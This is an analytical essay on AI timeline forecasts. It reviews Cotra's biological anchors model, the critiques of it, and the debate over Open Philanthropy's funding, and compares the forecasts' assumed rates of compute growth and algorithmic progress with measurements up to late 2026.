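Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the model was overconfident because it used fixed values for how fast compute gets cheaper and algorithms improve, instead of ranges that reflect a forecaster's uncertainty about these rates. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* makes the same objection and adds that using ranges would widen the final curve so much that the model might hardly reduce anyone's uncertainty. It also acknowledges that Cotra made modest claims and tried other inputs. Her conservative and aggressive versions convey the uncertainty better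 than her main curve does.

### Could anyone afford to repeat evolution?

In a prize-winning 2022 review, Jennifer Lin gave reasons to doubt that the network designs of that year would scale to AGI. A defender could answer that researchers would then search for a better design, and that evolution gives a rough upper limit on the computation this search should need. Lin's second objection, which addresses this answer, is that nobody knows how to describe a set of possible designs that includes one capable of AGI and is still small enough to search efficiently. Without such a description, the computation evolution used puts no limit on what the search might need.

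Other readers noticed that Cotra had counted the computation inside animals' brains but not the computation needed to simulate their environment. Animals evolved by finding food and avoiding predators, so a simulation of evolution would have to include both. Cotra thought the brains would probably take more computation than the environment, but said she was less sure of this for the evolution anchor than for the others.

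Cotra's assumptions make it look doubtful that simulating the environment would take little compute. The typical animal in her calculation is a worm whose nervous system performs 10,000 FLOP per second, so the environment adds little to the total only if simulating each worm's share of it takes less than that. If each share took a million FLOP per second, the total would rise from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴³ FLOP. On her trends, this would move the evolution anchor's date from 2077 to about 2230, because compute per dollar reaches its ceiling in 2078 and budgets then grow only as fast as the economy.

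The change would hardly affect Cotra's median, since she gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10 per cent. It matters more for Karnofsky's claim about 2100, which he supported partly by saying that developers would by then be able to afford as much computation as all the animals in history performed. Researchers might simulate evolution with far less computation than nature used, but the estimate would then depend on their ingenuity rather than on a quantity found in nature.

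### Alexander's verdict in 2022

Alexander reviewed the dispute in February 2022. He imagined a Victorian scientist who notices that the moon travels through space, measures it, and calculates when ships will be as large. With some fudging, Alexander got an answer of 2052. The scientist's mistake is to extrapolate size, which is easy to measure, when the obstacle is that nobody knows how to build a rocket.

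He also replied on Cotra's behalf that compute and understanding can replace each other. A researcher with no ideas could in principle rerun evolution, and a new idea only reduces the compute needed, so the model already includes new ideas as algorithmic progress. This works in theory, but a single idea may replace an enormous amount of compute. Yudkowsky's example of 2006 shows how badly a steady halving of compute requirements can describe a period in which somebody discovers how to use more compute at all.

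Alexander then entered his own numbers into Cotra's spreadsheet, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because his changes partly offset each other. He made algorithms improve faster, but he also made hardware prices fall more slowly and cut the largest budget to a tenth.

In the end he praised the report only faintly, saying that he did not "make an update of literally zero" after reading it. He had been persuaded to take it seriously by Shulman's account of how compute drives new methods and by a comparison showing that natural designs usually beat human ones by no more than a few orders of magnitude. But he already expected human-level AI around 2050, so the report gave him little reason to change his mind.

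### Who built on the report?

Karnofsky called the method the biggest influence on his timelines apart from other people's judgement. Davidson extended it in 2023 with a model in which AI speeds up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Alexander credits Cotra with bringing the idea of a time horizon into discussions of AI.

Kokotajlo, an enthusiastic user of the report, compared it to a climate model and thought forecasters should start from it and adjust it instead of averaging its answer with those of other methods. Someone who thought data was the real bottleneck, for example, could enter a higher compute requirement and make it fall as fast as they expected data collection to improve. Karnofsky rejected the comparison because climate models try to include every major influence on temperature, whereas Cotra had knowingly left out important factors.

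Kokotajlo's use of the report later led to an argument about credit. He had changed its inputs and got a median of about 2030. In December 2025 he confirmed that he saw his later work on short timelines as building directly on Cotra's. Another participant in the discussion replied that his models were "obviously not building on Cotra's thing". Yudkowsky said he couldn't imagine anyone building something sound on that foundation.

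Kokotajlo kept the structure of Cotra's model, in which a falling compute requirement meets a rising budget, and replaced her estimate of the requirement. Cotra deserves credit for the structure, which let him identify exactly where he disagreed with her. But his 2030 forecast shouldn't count as a success for biological anchors, because he reached it by replacing the estimate she had based on them.

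### Did late dates guide Open Philanthropy's grants?

The argument about credit was part of a larger one. That December, Yudkowsky wrote that Open Philanthropy and its allies in Oxford had expected AGI too late and had underestimated the risk that it would destroy humanity, and that these beliefs had controlled funding. He said Open Philanthropy staff had told him in person that the organisation's outlook was represented by Cotra's report and one by Carlsmith, which put the risk at about 5 per cent. He understood that grants to his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would depend on views like these.

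He asked for evidence that people who forecast earlier dates or higher risk had real power over money or publicity before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and promised to take it seriously. Evidence that the organisation had tolerated internal debate would not be enough for him.

People who had worked at Open Philanthropy or closely with it disputed his account:

- One wrote that scenarios with AI in under 30 years, or with a risk above 10 per cent, had strongly affected its decisions. Many staff thought they could do more good in those scenarios, and the respondent's impression was that most of the AI safety money had gone towards them.
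- Another answer held that most of the people making AI grants had thought the risk higher than Carlsmith did.
- Davidson published his model two months after ChatGPT, which might look like a late change of heart. An engineer on the project said that its main argument had existed since at least December 2021.

In 2017, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord had a median AI timeline of 15 years. In an exercise that year at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, eight people drew their own forecasts, and the median of their median dates was 2034. Another person recalled a private talk in 2018 at which two people close to Open Philanthropy took early dates seriously and asked the audience to keep this secret, because they feared persuading others to race for AI.

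These recollections are good evidence that many insiders expected AI well before 2050. They are weaker evidence about grants, and the respondent who described the funding was unsure how to measure it. They also support part of Yudkowsky's complaint, because if people who expected AI sooner kept quiet while the organisation published a median of 2050, outsiders and applicants would naturally take 2050 to be its view.

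Yudkowsky had said in advance that a public statement giving AGI a 10 per cent chance by 2036 would not excuse Open Philanthropy. He compared it to telling passengers on a sinking ship that it had a 10 per cent chance of going down within the week. The complaint has some force against what the organisation told the public, but it is less convincing against its grants, because a funder can sensibly spend most of its money on a 10 per cent possibility if the money would achieve more there.

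One respondent doubted that Yudkowsky's own dates had held up any better than Cotra's. In 2017 he had bet at even odds that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030, and in December 2022 he had suggested that a child conceived then might have a fair chance of living to see kindergarten. Yudkowsky answered that he had mainly replied to Cotra that nobody knew, and that admitting this is better than giving a wrong answer.

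### One wrong input or a faulty method?

Alexander returned to the report in 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and judged that Cotra had got nearly everything right except the speed of algorithmic progress. By his figures, she had assumed that algorithms would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while Epoch AI later estimated that they became three times as efficient. He concluded that correcting this one number would have brought Cotra very close to the dates forecasters now favour. When the analyst John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's version of the model, the resulting date for AGI was 2030.

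That test used Davidson's model. Cotra's behaves differently because she also limited how much algorithms could improve in total. For the medium-horizon anchor, she assumed that algorithmic efficiency would double every two years, up to a thousandfold improvement. The table keeps her other trends and changes only the assumptions about algorithms.

| Algorithmic progress from 2025 | Year the medium-horizon anchor becomes affordable |
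|---|---|
| Doubling every three years, as in the earlier calculation | 2049 |
| Doubling every two years, up to the limit (Cotra) | 2044 |
| Threefold a year, up to Cotra's limit | 2044 |
| Threefold a year, with no limit | 2035 |

Correcting only Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress brings the forecast date forward by less than a year. Algorithms would reach the assumed limit on their progress in 2031 instead of 2045, but hardware and budgets would not grow enough until 2044. A forecast near 2030 also requires removing the limit. Alexander is right that algorithms were the weak point, but Cotra guessed wrong about both the rate of progress and how much was left to discover, and the second is much harder to measure.

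A reply to Alexander on LessWrong criticized the report's method of multiplying rough guesses, which it said works well only when each guess is nearly right. If five guesses are each wrong by a factor of two in random directions, the result is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. But if the forecaster doesn't understand one of the quantities at all, that guess could be wrong by any amount, and the method fails. Most of the computation in the evolution anchor takes place in worms, which the reply took as a sign that Cotra's way of producing estimates was no longer tied to reality. It compared her estimates to those of an economist who predicts modest growth but also gives a 10 per cent chance to the return of Christ and another 10 per cent to helpful aliens, and argued that few people would trust even the modest prediction.

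The worm example supports a weaker conclusion than this, because Cotra gave that anchor little weight, and a crude figure for an extreme case doesn't make the other estimates wrong. The argument about multiplication applies better to horizon length, which she could barely narrow down, since estimating the other inputs carefully couldn't make up for that uncertainty.

However, an error of this size may not shift the forecast date much. A tenfold error in the compute requirement moves the date by less than two years at the growth rate implied by Cotra's inputs, about 3.6-fold a year, and by one year at the 10.7-fold rate in Epoch AI's data. This supports Alexander's view that the choice of anchor mattered less than the growth rates. It also means that a model with a badly wrong anchor could still give a reasonable date, so an accurate date would be little evidence that the brain was the right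 basis for the forecast.

The two sides also disagreed about whether Yudkowsky's new methods had arrived. In 2024 developers began training models to reason at length before answering. The reply described this as exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had meant, while Alexander thought it too small to count. Yudkowsky's essay supports the reply, since he wrote that even a modest improvement within deep learning would make Cotra's calculation obsolete if it cut costs much faster than by half every two years. By that standard, the input that Alexander calls a mistake is largely the same thing as the progress that Yudkowsky said Cotra could not foresee.

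Neither side can yet say who was right about the date. Alexander compares the corrected model with what forecasters believed in 2026. The reply declares Yudkowsky the winner, although Yudkowsky never published a probability for each year. One participant in the 2025 discussion defended Cotra's approach only as the "worst form of timelines prediction except all the other approaches".

A reader of the LessWrong reply described another option. In 2015 he was asked to estimate the market for carbon fibre in cars ten years later, and he found that reasonable assumptions gave answers more than a thousandfold apart. He left the estimate out of his report and explained what his employer should do in each case. Open Philanthropy could have used advice in that form. It mainly wanted to know whether to prepare for AI within 10 to 20 years, and Cotra's conservative and aggressive inputs gave opposite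 answers.

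## How do the forecasts compare with what had happened by late 2026?

Forecasts made between 2018 and 2022 mostly gave dates that were still in the future at the end of 2026, so it is too early to say whether they were right. The assumptions behind them are easier to check. Cotra, for example, had to assume how fast budgets would grow, chips would get cheaper and algorithms would improve, and researchers have since estimated all three rates.

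### Cotra's growth rates and the measured ones

Cotra expected spending to grow rapidly until 2025 and more slowly afterwards, so the table gives her yearly rates for each period. The last column uses Epoch AI's estimates, and its figure for compute per dollar is the growth in compute divided by the growth in cost.

| Yearly growth | Cotra, 2020–2025 | Cotra, after 2025 | Measured since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
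| Cost of the largest training run | 4-fold | 1.4-fold | 3.5-fold |
| Compute per dollar | 1.3-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Training compute | 5.3-fold | 1.9-fold | 5-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Counted only from 2025 | 1.3-fold | About 3-fold |
| Effective compute | 5.3-fold | 2.4-fold | About 15-fold |

Cotra's forecast of training compute up to 2025 was very close. She expected the richest developer to be able to afford 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP that year, and training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶.

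It is too early to judge Cotra's forecast that growth in training compute would slow to 1.9-fold a year after 2025. Training compute was still growing about fivefold a year in Epoch AI's latest estimate, but chip supply is growing only about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If growth in training compute slows to that rate, it will be not much faster than Cotra forecast.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* makes a harsher comparison, based on John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's model. Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected AI to get 3.6 times better each year, when it really got 10.7 times better. The 10.7 is the product of threefold algorithmic progress and 3.6-fold growth in compute, and Alexander seems to have mistaken the compute figure for Cotra's forecast. Her own factors for the years after 2025 multiply to about 2.4. Using that figure makes her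 error look larger, but the comparison is also unfair to her because it sets her rates for after 2025 beside data mostly from before.

Cotra's large mistake was about algorithms. Alexander also says she ignored the length of training runs, which have become longer. Her spending figures already allow for this, because she forecast the total cost of the compute for a run, and using the same chips for twice as long costs about twice as much.

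### Does faster growth account for the missing twenty years?

GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. If transformative AI needs about 10³⁴, effective compute has to grow 33-billion-fold. Starting from 2020, that would take about 28 years at 2.4-fold growth a year, giving 2048, or about 10 years at 10.7-fold, giving 2030. At 3.6-fold it would take about 19 years, giving 2039, which is another sign that 3.6 was not Cotra's rate.

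The target of 10³⁴ is a little low. Cotra's median for the medium-horizon anchor was 3 × 10³⁴, and Kokotajlo read her combined chart as giving about an even chance that 10³⁵ would be enough. Using 10³⁵ moves the slow-rate date two and a half years later, to 2050, and the fast-rate date one year later, to 2031.

The first of these matches Cotra's published median partly by luck. Growth of 2.4-fold a year from 2020 would have multiplied compute by 80 by 2025, whereas she expected it to rise about 1,300-fold. Leaving out that faster early growth makes the date too late. The division also leaves out the ceilings she put on budgets and algorithms, which slow growth in the 2030s and 2040s, and this makes the date too early. A single date also doesn't show how wide her forecast was.

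The medium-horizon anchor's date moves only to 2035, even with threefold algorithmic progress and no ceiling on it. To reach a date of 2030, a forecaster must also assume that budgets will keep growing as they did in the early 2020s.

Crox reached his date of 2030 by making two changes to Davidson's model, though Alexander presents it as the result of the first. Crox put in measured growth rates, which were faster and on their own moved the date for automating the whole economy from 2040 to late 2034. He also cut the compute requirement 5,000-fold, from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, because he judged that the models of 2024 could already automate about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks. That judgement is reasonable, though Crox admitted it was hard to base on data. Roughly half of the shift therefore came from a new guess about how far away AGI was, which is the kind of guess the biological anchors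 were meant to replace.

### Why did Cotra underestimate algorithmic progress?

Cotra had very little evidence. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's estimate that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. They also cited software for a standard set of optimisation problems, whose running time on fixed hardware had halved every 13 months for 21 years. A colleague told her that the results of an older study of six other fields were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months. She then lengthened the halving time.

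That adjustment explains less than a third of her error. A 16-month halving time is a 1.7-fold gain each year, so even the unadjusted figure was far below threefold. Alexander blames the choice of task. He says later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and hard ones.

Hernandez and Brown's own paper contained a hint of this. They found a 61-fold gain in machine translation over three years, or almost fourfold a year. In a comment on Alexander's article, David Schneider-Joseph pointed out that the paper's faster estimates came mainly from harder tasks and from transformers, the design behind the models Cotra was trying to forecast.

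*Open Thread 422* quotes another of Schneider-Joseph's points, which Alexander said he had not heard before. Cotra had placed the networks of 2020 relative to the brain by comparing human inventions with natural ones, such as dialysis machines with kidneys. Those comparisons would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040, even though algorithms would have been far worse in 2000 and far better in 2040. This matters more the faster algorithms improve. If they improve threefold a year, a five-year error in dating the algorithms that the estimate describes changes the compute requirement 243-fold.

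### How fast are algorithms improving?

Researchers now have many more estimates, and they disagree widely.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Transformative AI, from 2025 | 1.2- to 1.4-fold |
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Network designs and training methods, at 10²³ FLOP | 2.2-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold |
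| Epoch AI researcher | All training, best guess | 10-fold |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It also summarises the threefold estimate that Ho and colleagues published in 2024, which most later forecasts use. The analysis fits a line through models that reached a given level of ability with less compute than any earlier model, to measure how quickly the compute required fell. It includes post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or teaches it to reason.

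Matching an existing model can be much easier than building the first of its kind. In distillation, for example, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. A researcher at Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of BERT's performance with 3 per cent of its training compute, but which could be made only after BERT had been trained. MIRI's rate therefore suits forecasts of how soon others could copy the first transformative model, and forecasters should be wary of using it to predict when a laboratory will build that model.

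The same researcher's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. He describes the evidence as "pretty shoddy". Many estimates come from fitting a line to a handful of models, and some of those lines imply gains of 30,000-fold a year. Others use statistical models that assume every laboratory has equally good software at the same time. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could have made the growth rate estimated in one of the researcher's own papers up to nine times too high. A simpler check is to compare OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3. The newer model used about as much training compute and scores much better on MMLU, which implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

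A tenfold gain in efficiency each year is hard to explain by new algorithms. It would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, although the two designs are fairly similar. The Epoch AI researcher thinks better training data accounts for much of the difference. Developers have moved from raw web pages to text that they filter heavily or generate with other models, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data.

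The rest may come from a few improvements that help more at larger scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues found that a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the two curves to 10²³ FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold, nearly all of it from switching to transformers and from Chinchilla's better balance of parameters and data. This is a long extrapolation, since their largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP.

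If they are right, this helps explain Cotra's mistake. AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, so a measurement based on matching its performance would largely miss gains that appear only in much larger training runs. Their finding would also undermine the usual calculation of effective compute, which multiplies growth in compute by algorithmic progress as though the two were independent. Some of the measured progress would come from using old ideas at a larger scale, and it would slow if growth in compute slowed.

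Forecasters can't sensibly express some other improvements as a multiple of compute. For example, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes how the original transformer needed so much memory for long inputs that the chips spent almost all their time waiting. Later designs solved this problem, which more compute would not have done.

### Which anchors has effective compute passed?

The rate of algorithmic progress is so uncertain that Cotra's anchors could already have been passed or could still be decades away. If training compute has grown 10,000-fold since GPT-3, the largest runs of late 2026 use about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The table multiplies that figure by the gains from six and a half years of algorithmic progress at different rates.

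| Yearly algorithmic gain | Gain since GPT-3 | Effective compute (FLOP) | Anchors whose median it exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 6-fold | 2 × 10²⁸ | Lifetime |
| 2-fold | 90-fold | 3 × 10²⁹ | Lifetime |
| 3-fold | 1,300-fold | 4 × 10³⁰ | Lifetime |
| 10-fold | 3 million-fold | 10³⁴ | Lifetime, short horizon, genome |
| 50-fold | 110 billion-fold | 3 × 10³⁸ | All except evolution |

The last two rows probably overstate the total, because the Epoch AI researcher was estimating the current pace and much of the recent progress in post-training is new. Even so, the lifetime anchor, which Cotra gave only 5 per cent, looks wrong at any of these rates. Her definition of transformative AI requires the economy to grow ten times as fast, and it has not. At threefold a year, compute is still slightly short of the short-horizon anchor, which she gave 20 per cent. At tenfold, compute has passed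 the medians of three anchors with a combined weight of 35 per cent without producing transformative AI, and a forecaster should start to doubt them. However, these are medians of wide distributions, and the compute to train a model can exist before anyone has worked out how to use it.

### Branwen's two dates

Branwen's extension of the GPT-3 curve required 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, or about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP. His earlier date, 2027, assumed that compute would keep doubling every 3.4 months. The compute used in the largest runs has grown only about 10,000-fold since GPT-3, and would have to grow about 220-fold more to reach his target. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030, but Branwen's target is 7,000 times that threshold. If compute grows fivefold a year, a single run would reach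 his target around 2030.

If we count algorithmic progress at threefold a year, effective compute passed 2.2 million times GPT-3's in about spring 2026, a little before Branwen's first date. He also forecast that the cost of the run would fall to $1 billion in 2038. With threefold algorithmic progress and chips improving 1.4-fold a year, the cost reaches that level around the end of 2026, about 12 years early.

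Neither result is much evidence about AGI. Branwen's target was half of GPT-3's loss, which he took to be human level, but later experiments suggested that GPT-3 already predicted text better than people do. If his first date turns out to be close to the arrival of AGI, it will be because his errors about the growth of compute and the target happened to offset each other.

### The MATH contest

Test scores are easier to compare with forecasts, because forecasters can agree in advance on what counts. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, organised a contest in which forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks by June of each year from 2022 to 2025. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The best model at the time solved about 7 per cent of them, and the forecasters expected that to rise to 12.7 per cent by June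 2022 and about half by 2025.

Google's Minerva reached 50.3 per cent at the end of June 2022, three years ahead of that forecast. Scores on MMLU also rose faster than expected, to more than 67 per cent when the forecast was 57. Progress was slower than forecast on only one of the four benchmarks, which tests whether a program can recognise images altered to fool it. The best score there was 66.6 per cent, against a forecast of 70.4.

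Extrapolating from model size would have done even worse than the forecasters did. Hendrycks and colleagues, who created MATH, had calculated that on existing trends a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to solve 40 per cent of the problems. Minerva did so with 5.4 × 10¹¹. Google had trained PaLM further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics, had it write out its reasoning, and chosen the most common of many answers. A curve relating scores to parameters doesn't account for any of these steps. Cotra's forecast had the same failing, because better methods were harder to predict than growth in compute.

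### How the detailed forecasts turned out

Kokotajlo's "What 2026 looks like" has reached the end of its published chapters, so readers can now check nearly all of it.

| In the story | Year in the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Training the biggest models costs hundreds of millions of dollars | 2023 | GPT-4 cost more than $100 million |
| Investors lose their excitement | 2024 | Investment kept rising |
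| AI manages simple online errands | 2024 | Anthropic and OpenAI released early versions in October 2024 and January 2025 |
| AI plays Diplomacy as well as experts | 2025 | Meta's Cicero ranked among the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022 |
| Developers let models work longer before answering | 2025 | OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 |
| Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots | 2026 | More than a billion people use AI |
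| The internet splits into territories with their own censorship | 2026 | It has not split to the extent he described |

Kokotajlo predicted the technology more accurately than he predicted society, and the dates he gave for technical developments were more often too late than too early. His most consequential mistake was predicting a pause in 2024. A forecaster who believed him would have expected training compute to level off just when it was in fact passing 10²⁶ FLOP.

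In May 2022, Branwen made similar forecasts for the following two years, and he later added his verdicts in brackets to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*. He expected large companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their best models directly. He now calls this "the most important wrong prediction", because ChatGPT's success six months later panicked those companies into releasing everything. He doesn't feel bad about it, since nobody at OpenAI had foreseen the reaction either.

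His technical forecasts held up better, though unevenly:

- He expected video and music to follow images as things that models could generate, and they did.
- He thought PaLM's 540 billion parameters would be the high point for dense models, because Chinchilla had shown that developers should spend more on data. The largest dense model that Meta released in 2024 had 405 billion.
- He guessed that automated theorem proving might be close to a sudden improvement. In July 2024, DeepMind's programs solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
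- He predicted no major progress in self-driving cars, but by 2024 Waymo was selling driverless rides in several American cities.
- He expected large models to keep learning after release. By his own account, research continues to support the idea but nobody uses it in practice.
- He called China "overrated probably". DeepSeek came close to matching OpenAI's o1 within months, with less training compute.

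Branwen marks several of his own forecasts as wrong or unresolved, although people tend to grade themselves generously. His mistakes also show how much depends on events outside the laboratories. For example, DeepMind had been expected to enlarge Gato, a model that could chat, play games and control a robot arm. He reports that the project ended when Google merged its two AI groups and set them to work on a rival to ChatGPT.

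### Are METR's time horizons the same as Cotra's?

In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced a measure called the time horizon, which sounds like one of Cotra's inputs. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. METR found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and Alexander notes that the trend became steeper around 2024, when developers began training models to reason before answering. In February 2026 he put the time horizon of the leading models close to one day. By late 2026 they often finished software tasks that would take a person a day or more.

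*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses this to judge Cotra's anchors. Alexander considers the "seconds" anchor ruled out, because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and AGI has not arrived. He also doubts that AGI needs a horizon of years, because few projects take one person that long. A series of workers who each stay for less than a year can finish a long project. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, guessed that models would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months before they could seriously speed up their own development.

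Cotra's horizon length is how long feedback takes to arrive during training, while METR measures the length of the tasks a finished model can complete. A model trained mostly on feedback that arrives within seconds or minutes might still complete a day-long task. This is roughly what has happened, since predicting the next token is still a large part of training. Today's models' success on day-long tasks is therefore evidence for Cotra's shorter horizons, though Alexander takes it as evidence against them. Her short-horizon anchor also required about 10³¹ FLOP. If algorithms improve threefold a year, effective compute had not quite reached that level by late 2026, so nobody could have ruled out the anchor much earlier.

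If METR's trend continues, models that had reached a horizon of one working day in February 2026 would reach a working month in about the second half of 2028. This assumes between four and five doublings at seven months each, and the date would be sooner at the faster pace since 2024. The forecast is weakest when applied to real jobs, because METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Alexander also warns that the horizon needed for self-improvement may be a very different number on METR's chart.

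### Which dates can be judged already?

Legg's most likely year for roughly human-level AGI was 2025, and few people would say it arrived then. His average was 2028 and his range extended to 2036, and neither year has passed yet. Lohn and Musser expected that by about 2025 progress would depend mainly on better algorithms and specialised uses, but compute has continued to grow fivefold a year.

The medians from 2035 to 2060 are harder to score, because each belongs to a distribution that allowed for earlier and later dates. The probabilities for 2030 will be the first real test. Cotra's 2022 forecast gave transformative AI a 15 per cent chance by then, and the superforecasters gave AGI 1 per cent. If both events happen by 2030, the result will count heavily against the superforecasters' forecast, because Cotra will have given the outcome 15 times as much probability. If neither happens, the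 result will barely separate the two forecasts, because the superforecasters will have given that outcome 99 per cent and Cotra 85 per cent.

The surprises so far have favoured the earlier dates. Forecasters such as Kokotajlo, who trusted the structure of Cotra's model but doubted her estimate of the compute required, reached medians around 2030 several years before that view became common. By February 2026, Alexander described the usual range as the late 2020s to the 2040s, and he no longer found a date in the 2050s plausible unless current methods fail.

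### The loss record and the timelines of November 2026

Pretraining loss, the measure with which this kind of forecasting began, has recently started to fall faster. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published "Perplexity and Intelligence", a record of how well its base models predict the company's own code. METR analysed the data that month in "Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss" and calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it had from 2022 to 2025, whereas standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

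If the power law had kept its old slope, progress seven times faster would require effective compute that used to grow tenfold a year to grow about ten-million-fold. No plausible increase in chips could do that, so OpenAI must have found better methods or data, or changed the slope itself. The record covers less than a year of faster progress at one company, on one kind of text, and does not directly measure how well the models do other work. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the expectation, common among critics since 2020, that returns from pre-training would fade. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of further advances in pre-training as soon as 2027.

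Twelve days earlier, the AI Futures Project had moved its own forecasts to much earlier dates in its "Q3.5 Timelines Update". All the update's authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50 per cent chance of this happening before 2029. The authors give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

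Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. The Epoch AI researcher explains that this speedup will accelerate into rapid self-improvement if doubling research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency, and will die out if it doesn't. Published estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. Some are based on software improving only threefold a year, which may be too cautious. But if the largest gains appear only at greater scale, automated researchers would also need much more compute, which they can't produce by writing code.

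The AI Futures Project has at least chosen dates that people can check soon. The central claim of the November update will be settled by the start of 2028, whereas Cotra's readers waited five years to learn that she was right about compute and wrong about algorithms.
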